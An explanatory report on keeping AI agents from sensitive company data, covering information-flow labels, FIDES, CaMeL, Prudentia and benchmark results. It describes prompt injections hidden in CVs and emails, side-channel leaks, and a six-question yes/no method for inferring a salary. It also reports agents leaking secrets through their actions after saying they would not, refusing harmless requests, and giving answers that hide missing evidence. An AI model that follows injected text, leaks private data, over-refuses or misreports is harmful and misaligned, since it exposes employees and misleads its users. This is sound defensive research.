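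The software could instead check each new question against everything it has already answered, and refuse if the combination would reveal a record. This is more selective, but it makes access depend on who asks first. If the design manager asks for average pay in March, the sales manager might not be able to get the June figure. The software would also have to log everyone's questions, and it still couldn't account for what people know from elsewhere.

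### Answering as if the record did not exist

To hide the existence of a disciplinary case, the agent could give the same answer whether or not there is one. The simplest way is to remove excluded records from its search results, so that it reports finding nothing. The agent then doesn't reveal a case by refusing to discuss it, but its answers can mislead people. If an office manager who is about to order lunch asks whether any employee has a serious food allergy, "I found no record of one" could be dangerous when the allergy is listed in an excluded record.

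A better answer is "I can't search medical records, so please check with HR." The agent should answer every question about medical records this way, including questions about people who have none. This reveals that the zone exists, which staff probably know already, but not whose records are in it. The office manager learns that the answer is incomplete, though she has to look up the allergy herself.

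## Can tracking where information came from close the leaks?

Tracking can close many of the leaks through an agent's own summaries, messages and memory, but not those that start when a person copies a figure by hand or an agent works out a fact from data it is allowed to read. It also blocks a good deal of legitimate work, because a language model mixes everything in its context.

In information-flow control, software attaches labels to data, copies them to everything computed from that data, and checks them before each action. A label on a salary still applies after the salary is copied out of the payroll folder, unlike a deny rule on the folder. Copilot's inherited labels are a simple version of this that works on whole documents.

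### How labels spread and what they block

The labels need an order, from looser to stricter. The simplest system has two, public and secret. A more useful kind of label lists who may read the data, and removing a name makes it stricter. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example with two documents. If A, B and C may read one, and B, C and D may read the other, only B and C may read anything derived from both:

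{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An output therefore takes the strictest label among its inputs, or, with lists of readers, only the names that appear on every list. Before a tool sends anything, the software checks that every recipient is on the output's list:

recipients ⊆ permitted readers

Suppose the owner of the 20-person company lets a payroll agent into the zone. The office manager asks it to email the design manager a summary of next year's costs.

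| Step | Who may read the agent's context |
|---|---|
| The office manager makes the request | Everyone at the company |
| The agent reads the software budget | Owner, office manager, design manager |
| The agent reads the salary spreadsheet | Owner, office manager |
| The agent writes the summary | Owner, office manager |
| The agent tries to email it to the design manager | Owner, office manager, so the software refuses |

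If the agent saves the summary to its memory, the entry keeps the label limiting it to the same two readers, so the junior designer's question a month later can't retrieve it. The office manager's request for discretion was lost when the agent condensed the conversation, but the label stays whether or not a model repeats it. An instruction hidden in a CV can't change the result either, because ordinary code compares the lists.

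This protects the salary from people. To enforce a no-AI zone, the software also has to check the label before text reaches a model. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a system that confirms it has permission before sharing private data with a model. The model's output keeps the labels of its input. The company could then list the payroll agent as a permitted reader of salaries and leave out the general office agent.

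A second set of labels records whether data is trustworthy. A CV from a stranger is untrusted, and so is anything an agent writes after reading it. The usual rule lets an agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if everything that led to the decision was trusted. This rule is meant to prevent prompt injection, and most published experiments test it more thoroughly than they test secrecy.

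### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee in this field is noninterference, which means that changing a secret must not change anything an outsider can see. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the company's data that differ only in the senior designer's salary. Noninterference requires that:

what the junior designer sees given d₁ = what the junior designer sees given d₂

*AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that later work on programming languages relaxed this definition to allow explicitly permitted flows, since most useful systems have to release some information.

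Agents can break noninterference without writing the secret anywhere. Suppose the office manager tells the payroll agent to book a meeting room for a pay review if the senior designer earns more than $60,000. The booking doesn't contain the salary, but a junior designer who knows about the instruction can tell from the calendar whether the senior designer earns more than that.

Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full noninterference. It covers the data an agent sends but not what its choice of actions reveals. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could hardly use any tool with a publicly visible effect. Their guarantee also doesn't cover clues such as response times.

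*AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents that had learned a private fact and then visited another site. In 1,383 sessions, the agent had written in its memory that it would not share the fact, but in 784 of those sessions (56.7%) its choices on the other site still revealed it. In one case, Claude noted that it would not share which subscription the user had, then opened the help guide for that subscription.

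### Label creep

In an ordinary program, software can often track which inputs affected a result. If a program adds rent to software costs, the total doesn't depend on salaries, even if the program also read them. A language model uses its whole context to produce each word, so any document there may have influenced any part of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, software has to treat each output as depending on all the inputs.

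The labels therefore only get stricter, a problem known as label creep. If the payroll agent opens one payslip, everything it writes afterwards in that conversation counts as payroll data. It then can't email the caterer a lunch order, even though the order has nothing to do with anyone's pay.

Some researchers try to estimate which inputs affected the answer. One method finds a smaller set of inputs that leads to a similar answer, then has the model write the answer again from those alone. *GIF* (2026) instead scores how strongly each labelled word in the context affected each word of the output, and software can block the output if the score passes a threshold. Such scores should allow more ordinary work, but they suit a no-AI zone less well, because an output that scores just below the threshold may still reveal a salary.

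### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that limits label creep by keeping restricted text out of the planning model's context. The planning model is the one that decides which tools to use. When it asks for the latest emails, for example, FIDES works as follows:

1. The email tool returns the messages with their labels.
2. If a label is stricter than that of the current context, FIDES stores the text in a variable. The planning model receives only a name, such as #read_emails_0.
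3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for instance to forward the emails.
4. If it needs something from the contents, it can send a question to a separate model that has no tools. That model's answer goes into another variable.
5. The planning model can open a variable, but its context then takes on the stricter label.

The planning model can also limit the form of the separate model's answer, for example to yes or no. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if anyone has asked for a meeting. The separate model reads the emails and answers yes. The planning model reads only that answer, then has the separate model put the date and names into a variable for the calendar tool. A malicious email might cause a wrong answer, but it can hardly give the planning model new instructions through a yes or no.

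Step 3 could be very useful for payroll. A plain exclusion leaves the agent with no payslip to send to the accountant, but with a variable it could attach the payslip without any model reading it. Step 4 doesn't fit a strict no-AI zone, because the separate model is also an AI and reads the full text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications, along with attacks hidden in the data. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without any attacks.

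| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows how much label creep can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. FIDES recovered some of the loss, completing 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. With OpenAI's o1, which is stronger at reasoning, the advantage was 16 points. FIDES did worse on travel because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

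The security came from the checks. In the attack tests without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either.

Many of the tasks FIDES failed were ones it was supposed to block. Several banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior a prompt injection relies on.

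These results provide less evidence about keeping payroll secret. In the tests, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, although its design also allows them for confidential data. The researchers also had to invent the labels, because AgentDojo has none.

### How CaMeL differs

CaMeL, another 2025 system, also separates a planning model from one that reads untrusted text. Its planning model writes the whole plan as a program before any tool returns data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the data can then determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. FIDES plans one step at a time, so its planning model can open a variable and change the plan, but opening the variable results in a stricter label.

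Suppose the office manager asks an agent to do whatever is on her to-do list. CaMeL can't plan the tasks without the contents of the list. FIDES can read the list, but it may then need approval for each task.

The two systems also represent permissions differently. Girrens and Wang (2026) report in *SPA* that CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and that each tool has its own rules for using that record. These rules can be more precise than a comparison of two labels, but the protection depends on someone writing every rule correctly.

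### Planning around the labels

The AgentDojo comparison overstates the drawbacks of tracking. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that the tracked agents had to finish without human help. In real use, an unprotected agent would ask a person to approve each consequential action, but the benchmark let it proceed as if each had been approved. The researchers therefore also counted approvals.

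Their system, Prudentia, published in February 2026, adds three things to FIDES. The planning model receives the labels and each tool's rules, so it can avoid calls that would fail. Before opening a variable, it has to explain why and list the calls it intends to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse, or vouch for, a piece of untrusted data. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

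The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks each system completed with no approvals at all, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

| System | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. With unlimited approvals, Prudentia's completion rate was slightly lower than FIDES's, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

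Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve harmless actions and stop malicious ones. That seems optimistic, given how readily Claude Code's users approve requests, though people might pay more attention if they saw fewer requests. *APPA* (2026) describes software that tries to avoid some of these interruptions. When a check blocks an action, the software looks for a way to continue that the organisation has already authorised.

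### Labels on files and saved results

A label doesn't help much if it disappears when the agent saves its work. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell for agents that stores labels with the files, so the labels still apply in a new session or after a file moves to another path.

Flowsh also catches scripts that get past deny rules. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files the command opens, and combines their labels. It checks each network request before letting it out and keeps changes to files separate until the command has finished. If an action would break a rule, the user can approve or refuse it.

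The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

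This approach could help with Roy's compiler, which has to read secret models that the agent must not see. Flowsh could let the compiler read them and label whatever it printed, and the agent's software could then withhold the labelled text from the AI model. This would also hide the compiler's error messages from the agent, unless someone released them.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, applies the same idea to an agent's saved results. Each result keeps its label, and in later conversations the planning model receives only a description of it, such as "invoice from Acme". With the checks on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of SPA's failures were on tasks that required a sensitive action based on untrusted data. SPA also never lets the planning model revise a rejected plan, because an attacker could exploit repeated attempts.

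### Finding paraphrased leaks afterwards

The strictest-label rule doesn't have to recognise a paraphrase, because it labels everything the model writes. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, introduced in April, takes the opposite approach. It goes through the agent's logs afterwards and tries to establish which sources really affected which actions:

1. It adds a unique code to the text that a tool returns, and looks for that code in the agent's later actions.
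2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It uses embeddings to look for similar meanings, comparing first the whole source and then smaller parts of it.
4. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way had the source contained nothing relevant.

The last step looks for influence that leaves no text behind, such as the room booking that revealed a salary. NeuroTaint also saves its labels alongside the agent's memory. In one test case, an agent stored a confidential revenue forecast and used it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint traced the report back to the forecast.

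Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from a source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. FIDES found 54.0%, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct. Most of the flows NeuroTaint missed had gone through repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory.

The comparison is probably unfair to FIDES. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint looks for, whereas FIDES is designed to block anything that might be unsafe, so some false alarms are expected. FIDES also raised no alarms in the 80 scenarios from four of the 20 agent frameworks, which suggests it may not have been working properly with them.

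NeuroTaint can't prevent a leak, because it runs after the agent has acted. It could still help the 20-person company find and delete a salary in an old memory entry before the junior designer asks about freelancers.

### Would a different arrangement of agents help?

If one agent's context fills up with strict labels, a company could divide the work among several agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured in November how much this helps, using a simulation with no language models. Agents are points on a graph, and lines show which of them can communicate. Each task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. Certain calls bring in secret data, and any agent that receives some of it gets a strict label that nobody can remove.

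The researchers measured lost usefulness as:

loss = tool calls that bring in secrets or run under the strict label ÷ all tool calls

They then subtracted the loss in an ideal arrangement, where agents that need each other's results communicate directly and no others are connected. The remainder, called the excess loss, is what a company could avoid by rearranging its agents.

Excess loss grew as tasks went from 4 tool calls to 20, except where all the agents could communicate directly. Longer tasks involve more exchanges between agents, and each one that goes through an intermediary can spread the label. In a star arrangement, for example, every message passes through a coordinator. Once the coordinator has relayed a salary, it has the strict label, and so does every agent it contacts afterwards, even if the message has nothing to do with the salary. With five agents and 4 secret calls out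 of 20, the excess was about 5 percentage points for a star and 3 for a ring.

Three changes reduced the overall loss:

- **More direct connections.** Fewer messages then go through agents that don't need them.
- **More agents.** Each has a separate context, so a secret affects a smaller share of the work. But if every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190.
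- **Keeping secret tools together.** If one agent handles all the payroll tools, the other agents are less likely to pick up the label.

None of these can remove the loss entirely. If a hiring recommendation depends on current salaries, the agent that writes it has to receive the salary data, however the company arranges the other agents. The calls that fetch secrets also count towards the loss, so if 10 of a task's 20 calls fetch secrets, the loss is at least 50%.

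The measure probably overstates the practical damage, because a call under a strict label doesn't necessarily fail. A payroll agent can still send its summary to the office manager, who is allowed to read it. Gregory and colleagues have not yet tested real agents, so their research is better evidence of which arrangements spread labels than of how much work a company would lose.

### Releasing information on purpose

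The remaining way to loosen a label is declassification, an authorised decision to release information from a stricter label to a looser one. *Agent libOS* (2026) sets out the four questions that researchers use to classify such decisions. For the June pay run, the owner might answer them like this:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What may the software release? | Whether the pay run has gone through, yes or no |
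| Who may authorise it? | The owner |
| Where may it go? | To the design manager's agent |
| When? | Once, after the pay date |

Agent libOS ties each approval to release information to the exact text, the recipient and the version of the source, and each approval works only once. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless sentence and then send a different one.

The agent that requests information should not write the rule for releasing it. In *MNC* (2026), the application or whoever sets its policy decides what to release. A release should also not depend on untrusted text, because an applicant could otherwise use a CV to make the payroll agent request a release.

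Endorsement carries a similar risk. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that even a fully compromised model can't produce a plan that breaks the rules, as long as the plan never endorses untrusted data. Both attacks that succeeded in its tests used a plan that endorsed such data. A person or a fixed rule should decide when to allow these exceptions, because a planning model may be too willing to grant them.

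Prudentia lets users endorse data, but it doesn't let them declassify data in advance. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the decision to reveal private data depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each action that would send it.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals one bit of information, enough to distinguish two possibilities. With n such answers, a questioner can distinguish up to 2ⁿ. Suppose the junior designer knows that the senior designer earns a whole number of thousands between $40,000 and $103,000. That leaves 64 possibilities, or 2⁶, so six questions are enough:

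| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Is it at least $72,000? | No | $40,000–$71,000 |
| Is it at least $56,000? | Yes | $56,000–$71,000 |
| Is it at least $64,000? | No | $56,000–$63,000 |
| Is it at least $60,000? | Yes | $60,000–$63,000 |
| Is it at least $62,000? | No | $60,000–$61,000 |
| Is it at least $61,000? | Yes | $61,000 |

FIDES can include the form of an answer in its label, so a rule can treat a yes or no more leniently than free text. This is sensible for preventing prompt injection, because a single yes can hardly contain an instruction, but it is riskier for protecting secrets. Software that releases yes-or-no answers about pay has to limit the total number. Sometimes a single answer reveals the whole secret, such as whether an employee has an open disciplinary case.

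### What tracking can't cover

Tracking stops when information leaves the software that tracks it. When the office manager reads the salary on her screen and types it into an email, the software treats it as new text with no connection to payroll. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, which would still keep the junior designer out. But once the design manager reads the figure aloud in a meeting, the meeting notes have no link to the email. Agent libOS also doesn't control what recipients do after delivery, so the accountant could paste a payslip into another company's AI tool.

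The labels also have to be right at the start. FIDES relies on data arriving with a suitable label or on software being able to work one out. Even its rule for emails can be wrong, since someone may have shared a message more widely. The proof in *The LLMbda Calculus* likewise depends on developers labelling every source correctly and keeping a check on every sensitive tool. If the old salary spreadsheet in the all-staff folder is labelled as readable by everyone, the software will copy that label to every summary of it.

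Correct labels don't prevent inference from permitted data. All 20 employees are allowed to read the March and June reports, so the strictest-label rule lets all 20 read anything an agent computes from them, including the newcomer's salary. To prevent this, somebody has to notice that the two reports together reveal a salary and give at least one a stricter label.

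## What does exclusion cost in usefulness, and how does this differ between HR, finance and medicine?

Excluding an agent from sensitive data makes it only slightly less useful when few tasks need the data, but much less useful when the data is central to the work. The loss is probably smallest for most HR files, larger in finance, and largest in medicine, where a fact hidden from the agent can change a patient's treatment.

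At the 20-person company, a payroll zone would stop the agent from checking payslips. It would also make the agent worse at some other work, such as drafting the annual budget, because the agent wouldn't know which figures were missing. The office manager would have to do more by hand. Some employees might paste payroll data into an unapproved AI tool, which would bring back the risk the owner was trying to remove.

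### Tasks the agent can no longer complete

Most of the evidence on lost tasks comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of restricting a GPT-4o agent. In one, a model predicted which tools a task would need, and the software removed the others. In the other, their AgentSandbox system gave a temporary agent only the data the task required. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

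| Tasks | No restriction | Other tools removed | Only the required data supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 87.5 | 68.8 | 87.5 |
| Slack | 95.2 | 76.2 | 90.5 |
| Travel | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Office | 77.5 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Average of the four | 83.8 | 71.2 | 82.0 |

Removing whole tools reduced usefulness by about 13 percentage points on average, and limiting the data reduced it by about 2. The task groups are small, so the five-point gain on travel comes from a single task and probably means nothing. The loss of almost 19 points on banking comes from only three tasks, but it makes sense because an agent can't pay a bill without the payment tool.

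*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts individual tool calls instead of whole tools, using rules such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". A language model writes these rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Software with no language model then checks whether each revision would widen the agent's powers. Narrower rules take effect immediately, and wider ones need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

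Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. However, in that test the researchers automatically approved every rule that gave the agent wider permissions. If an organisation refused some of those rules, its agent would presumably complete fewer tasks.

Progent did less well in a rival team's tests. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) compares it with a system that issues a short-lived permit for each action, such as one payment within 30 seconds to a recipient the user has named. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 78.4% for AGENTCAP and about 81% for an unrestricted agent. Progent's automatic rules often blocked legitimate values that the model had not allowed for. AGENTCAP reduced task completion by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with the newer GPT-5.4.

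AGENTCAP had an advantage in this comparison because its developers wrote its rules after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A company writing rules for next month's work can't do that. The developers also ran each test only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

*SkillScope* (2026) reports the largest loss. It studies skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. Some skills took actions that a particular task didn't need, such as collecting extra data. When the researchers deleted those actions from the skills, agents completed only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, or 58%. Agents completed all 249 when the researchers instead allowed each action only if the task needed it.

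Many of the conditions behind that second result were written instructions that the model had to interpret, and agents still took unnecessary actions in 54 of the original 472 cases. The method appears to add protection without reducing usefulness, and it is a good way to tidy up a skill, but a no-AI zone needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Overall, these agents lost much less usefulness under precise restrictions than under blunt ones. They also lost less than under strict label checks, which roughly halved completion of AgentDojo's office tasks. None of the experiments measured the effect of a payroll zone, because the researchers were mainly trying to stop attacks. If a task needs a salary, an agent can't complete it without one, however precise the restriction. An organisation therefore has to look through its own agent's recent work and count the tasks that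 used the data.

### Leaving the data in and asking for discretion

A company could keep the agent able to do every task by giving it all the data and telling it to use only what it needs. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and the software platform GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, email or note that mixed useful information with irrelevant private details. In one, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code using a conversation that also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence.

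The researchers then added an instruction that explained which information was sensitive and gave worked examples. With GPT-4o, the share of runs without a leak rose from 63.8% to 91.5%, while task completion fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. Completion fell for all six models, by 1.6 to 5.7 points, mostly because the agents refused harmless requests such as commenting on a post.

A four-point loss is small, but the models tested are from an older generation, and GPT-4o still leaked in about one run in 12 even with the instruction. The agent also read all the private details, which a no-AI zone is meant to prevent.

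The trade-off is worse when a task requires the private detail itself. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on documents such as payslips, HR files and medical records. One request required the model to pass a private detail to a tool, such as an account number to a payment system. A separate request asked the model for the detail. Every model that completed more than 60% of the tasks revealed the detail at least 73% of the time when asked.

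Privacy instructions reduced leaks but also the number of completed tasks, and instructions found by an automatic search had the same trade-off. With a privacy instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 30 percentage points more tasks on company documents when the request said that the user was authorised, but it also leaked 26.4 points more often. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so the model was refusing honest users without reliably stopping dishonest ones.

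TRAP counts every disclosure as a leak, even one to someone allowed to see the document, because the model can't verify who is typing. This standard is too strict for an office where software has already checked the user's login. The results still show that a company can't expect an instruction to keep both the model useful and the document secret.

### Answers that look complete

An agent may finish a task using only the documents it can read and give a wrong answer. People may not notice the error, whereas they would see that a task had failed.

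*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent reviewing the purchase of a medical technology company. The documents it can read support going ahead cautiously, but a restricted document describes an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. Even though the permissions work correctly, the agent could cause an expensive mistake if it recommends the purchase without saying that its evidence is incomplete.

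The benchmark has 72 such tasks across company purchases, compliance audits and security incidents. It mainly measures how often an agent gives a complete-looking answer when important evidence is missing, without correctly reporting the gap. In early tests on company purchases, Claude Opus never did this, GPT-4o did it in one task in 21 (about 5%), and Claude Haiku did it much more often.

The results for the stronger models are encouraging, but in the example above the agent could read a document stating that the review excluded restricted material. Ordinary search tools rarely provide such a warning. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many return a first page or a limited number of results without indicating what they left out. A better model can't fix this, because the missing information isn't in its context.

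*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) shows what can happen when agents aren't warned that information is missing. It tested customer-support agents that AI systems had built from a company's documents. When the researchers deleted the policy passages that decided certain cases, the agents' scores fell by a median of 15 percentage points. In one case, the deleted passage named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Agents built by six of the seven systems sent every request to a team mentioned only in an old note, and assured customers that this was correct. The passages were missing rather than confidential, but an agent kept out of a no-AI zone faces the same lack of information.

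Agents may also fail to ask whoever has the missing data. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate private files had to work together. Lead agents often went ahead without missing documents, or reported that nobody had provided them, without contacting the agents that had them. They were much more likely to ask when the task description included which agent held which document.

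For the 20-person company, this suggests adding a standard notice to every answer about staff costs: "This answer excludes payroll. Ask the office manager for those figures." Without the notice, anyone would notice if a budget left out all $1.2 million of pay, but they probably wouldn't notice a missing $4,000 bonus.

### Staff time and unapproved tools

When the agent can't do a task, staff have to do it by hand or leave it undone. Looking up one salary takes the office manager a minute, but comparing a year of payslips with bank payments could take all afternoon.

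Employees may also turn to tools that the company doesn't control. Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025), in *Blocking shadow agents won't work. Here's a more secure way forward*, argue that blocking AI has often increased unapproved use, and that blocking agents will probably do the same. They give no figures for the claim. They work in Google Cloud's security office, and Google sells approved agents, so it has an interest in customers not blocking them.

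Surveys show that many people ignore bans. Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, surveyed more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries in 2023. Of those who used generative AI at work, 55% had used unapproved tools and 40% had used banned ones. Software AG, another software company, surveyed 6,000 office workers in 2024. About half used AI tools that their employer hadn't provided, and 46% said they would keep using their AI tools even if their employer banned them.

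Both companies benefit from the conclusion that employers should buy AI instead of forbidding it. The surveys are also old for this subject and cover AI tools in general. Neither survey compares the same workplace before and after a ban, so they can't show how much unapproved use a ban causes. Someone who would have used a private chatbot anyway shouldn't be counted against the ban.

A no-AI zone should cause less of this than a general ban, because staff can still use an approved agent for everything else. The risk is greatest with tedious, frequent tasks. If the office manager spends an afternoon every month comparing payslips with payments, the owner should expect her to look for a shortcut, and it would be better to provide a safe one.

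### A worked calculation

Suppose an organisation's agent does 10,000 tasks a month, and 4% of them need payroll data. Having the agent do one of these tasks is worth $15, which is 20 minutes of an employee's time at $45 an hour. Excluding payroll would therefore cost:

10,000 × 4% × $15 = 400 × $15 = $6,000 a month

Now suppose that one payroll task in 2,000 causes a leak, and a leak costs $50,000 on average. Without an exclusion, the expected harm is:

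400 ÷ 2,000 × $50,000 = $10,000 a month

Whether exclusion is worth the lost usefulness depends on how much of the harm from leaks it prevents. Even with exclusion in place, a salary can still be exposed through old indexes, summaries and inference.

| Share of harm prevented | Harm avoided | Usefulness lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5,000 | $6,000 | −$1,000 |
| 60% | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
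| 70% | $7,000 | $6,000 | +$1,000 |

The number of tasks doesn't affect which side is larger, because it multiplies both. For a single payroll task, exclusion pays if:

share of harm prevented × chance of a leak × cost of a leak > value of the task

If one task in 2,000 causes a $50,000 leak, the expected harm is $25 a task. Exclusion costs $15 a task, so it has to prevent more than 60% of that harm to save more than it costs. If only one task in 4,000 caused a leak, the expected harm would be $12.50 a task, and even a perfect exclusion would cost more than it saved.

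The decision depends heavily on the chance of a leak, which is the number an organisation is least likely to know. Leak rates from published experiments can't stand in for it, because researchers usually choose tasks that encourage leaks. It makes sense to try several values and see whether the decision changes.

The calculation so far leaves out the other costs of exclusion, and small amounts can reverse the result. Take the case where exclusion prevents 70% of the harm and saves $1,000:

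- If missing payroll data spoils 1% of the other 9,600 tasks, and each costs $15 to redo, the company loses another $1,440.
- If employees take 20 of the 400 payroll tasks to an unapproved tool that leaks once in 400 tasks, the expected harm rises by 20 ÷ 400 × $50,000 = $2,500. They get back $300 of usefulness, so the company loses $2,200.

Either of these would make the exclusion a bad deal on average, but a small company might still want it. At the assumed rate, a leak happens about once every five months, and a single $50,000 loss could do more damage than the same amount spread over several years. The owner may also forget to count the harm to the employee whose salary becomes public.

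A partial measure can bring a larger net gain than full exclusion. If hiding account numbers reduces usefulness by 10%, or $600, and prevents half the harm, or $5,000, the organisation gains $4,400. The owner should therefore compare exclusion with the alternatives as well as with doing nothing.

### Alternatives to full exclusion

**Redaction** removes the sensitive parts of a document before the agent reads it. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how the resulting loss in usefulness varies. They took 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the prompt with and without that statement. They then scored the difference using a reward model, which is trained to rate answers.

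When users asked for a specific task, removing health details raised the score by 0.19 because the details were irrelevant, while removing information about the user's relationships lowered it by 14.25. Replacing health details with invented ones scored 14.04 points worse than deleting them, because the model treated the invented facts as true. These scores have no natural unit, so they rank the choices but don't measure how many tasks would fail.

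Other evidence on redaction is mixed. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model preferred answers to the original prompts over answers to redacted ones about 75–80% of the time, but the tests used small models and samples of 20 to 50, and the other answers may still have been usable. Wang and colleagues found that task success barely changed when a fixed program removed sensitive details from messages between agents. *RedacBench* (2026) notes that redaction software can miss sensitive information or remove too much.

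Placeholders, like those Claude Code uses for secret keys, work better when an agent only has to pass a value along than when it has to calculate with it. For example, an agent can put a hidden account number on a payment form, but it can't work out a 3% raise from a hidden salary. Moon and colleagues put placeholders in the TRAP documents using software that knew exactly where the private values were. Models then withheld at least 90% of the values and completed about as many tasks as before. Both results got worse when the software had to find the values itself in pictures of documents.

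**Read-only access** costs little when the work is mostly searching and checking, but it doesn't keep anything confidential from the agent.

**Aggregates** give the agent totals or averages instead of individual records. They work for planning if the groups are large enough to hide each person. Lahjouji and Colaco describe first deciding how accurate an answer has to be, then revealing as little as possible to reach that accuracy. The owner might decide that a budget needs total pay to within 2% and have the payroll software release only a rounded total.

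**Approval** keeps the task possible but takes someone's time. In Progent's tests, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every request to widen them. Those reviewers were taking part in a security experiment, so they were probably more careful than a busy office manager would be.

### HR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to use only the personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. This principle, called data minimisation, limits what an HR agent should read but doesn't ban agents. An agent drafting a job advertisement shouldn't have access to anyone's salary, while an agent checking the pay run may need salaries but not the reasons for sick leave.

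The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An organisation may not process this data unless an exception applies, such as when employment law requires it. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

Salary isn't special category data, but payroll files can contain some. A deduction for union dues reveals union membership, and in Germany the church tax on a payslip can reveal a person's religion. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules also cover data that reveals a special category indirectly. A company that excludes its medical folder but lets an agent read every payslip may therefore still be giving the agent some of its most sensitive data.

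Keeping AI agents out of sick notes, complaints and disciplinary files probably makes them only slightly less useful to most companies. Few routine tasks need these records, and the tasks that do, such as deciding whether to dismiss someone, need a person's judgement anyway. Payroll is harder to exclude because it involves a lot of repetitive checking. Ordinary payroll software can do much of this checking without a language model, and can give the agent only the number of payslips that need attention.

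Exclusion can also hide unfair treatment. An agent with no data on sex or ethnic origin can't check whether a company pays groups differently for the same work. At a large employer, totals by group would allow this check. At the 20-person company, the groups would be small enough that totals could reveal individual salaries, so the owner should do the comparison by hand.

### Finance

Financial companies have long kept information from some of their own staff. A bank's advisers may know that a client is about to buy one of its own competitors, while the bank's traders deal in the shares of both companies. US law requires brokers to maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of such information. Banks usually comply by setting up information barriers, which keep the advisers' files and conversations away from the traders.

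An agent that serves both departments could break the barrier without anyone asking it to. If it saves a note about the purchase while helping an adviser and later loads that note for a trader, the trader has inside information. The bank therefore needs separate agents on each side, with separate indexes and memory. The advisers' agent may still read the deal files, so this excludes some agents rather than all AI.

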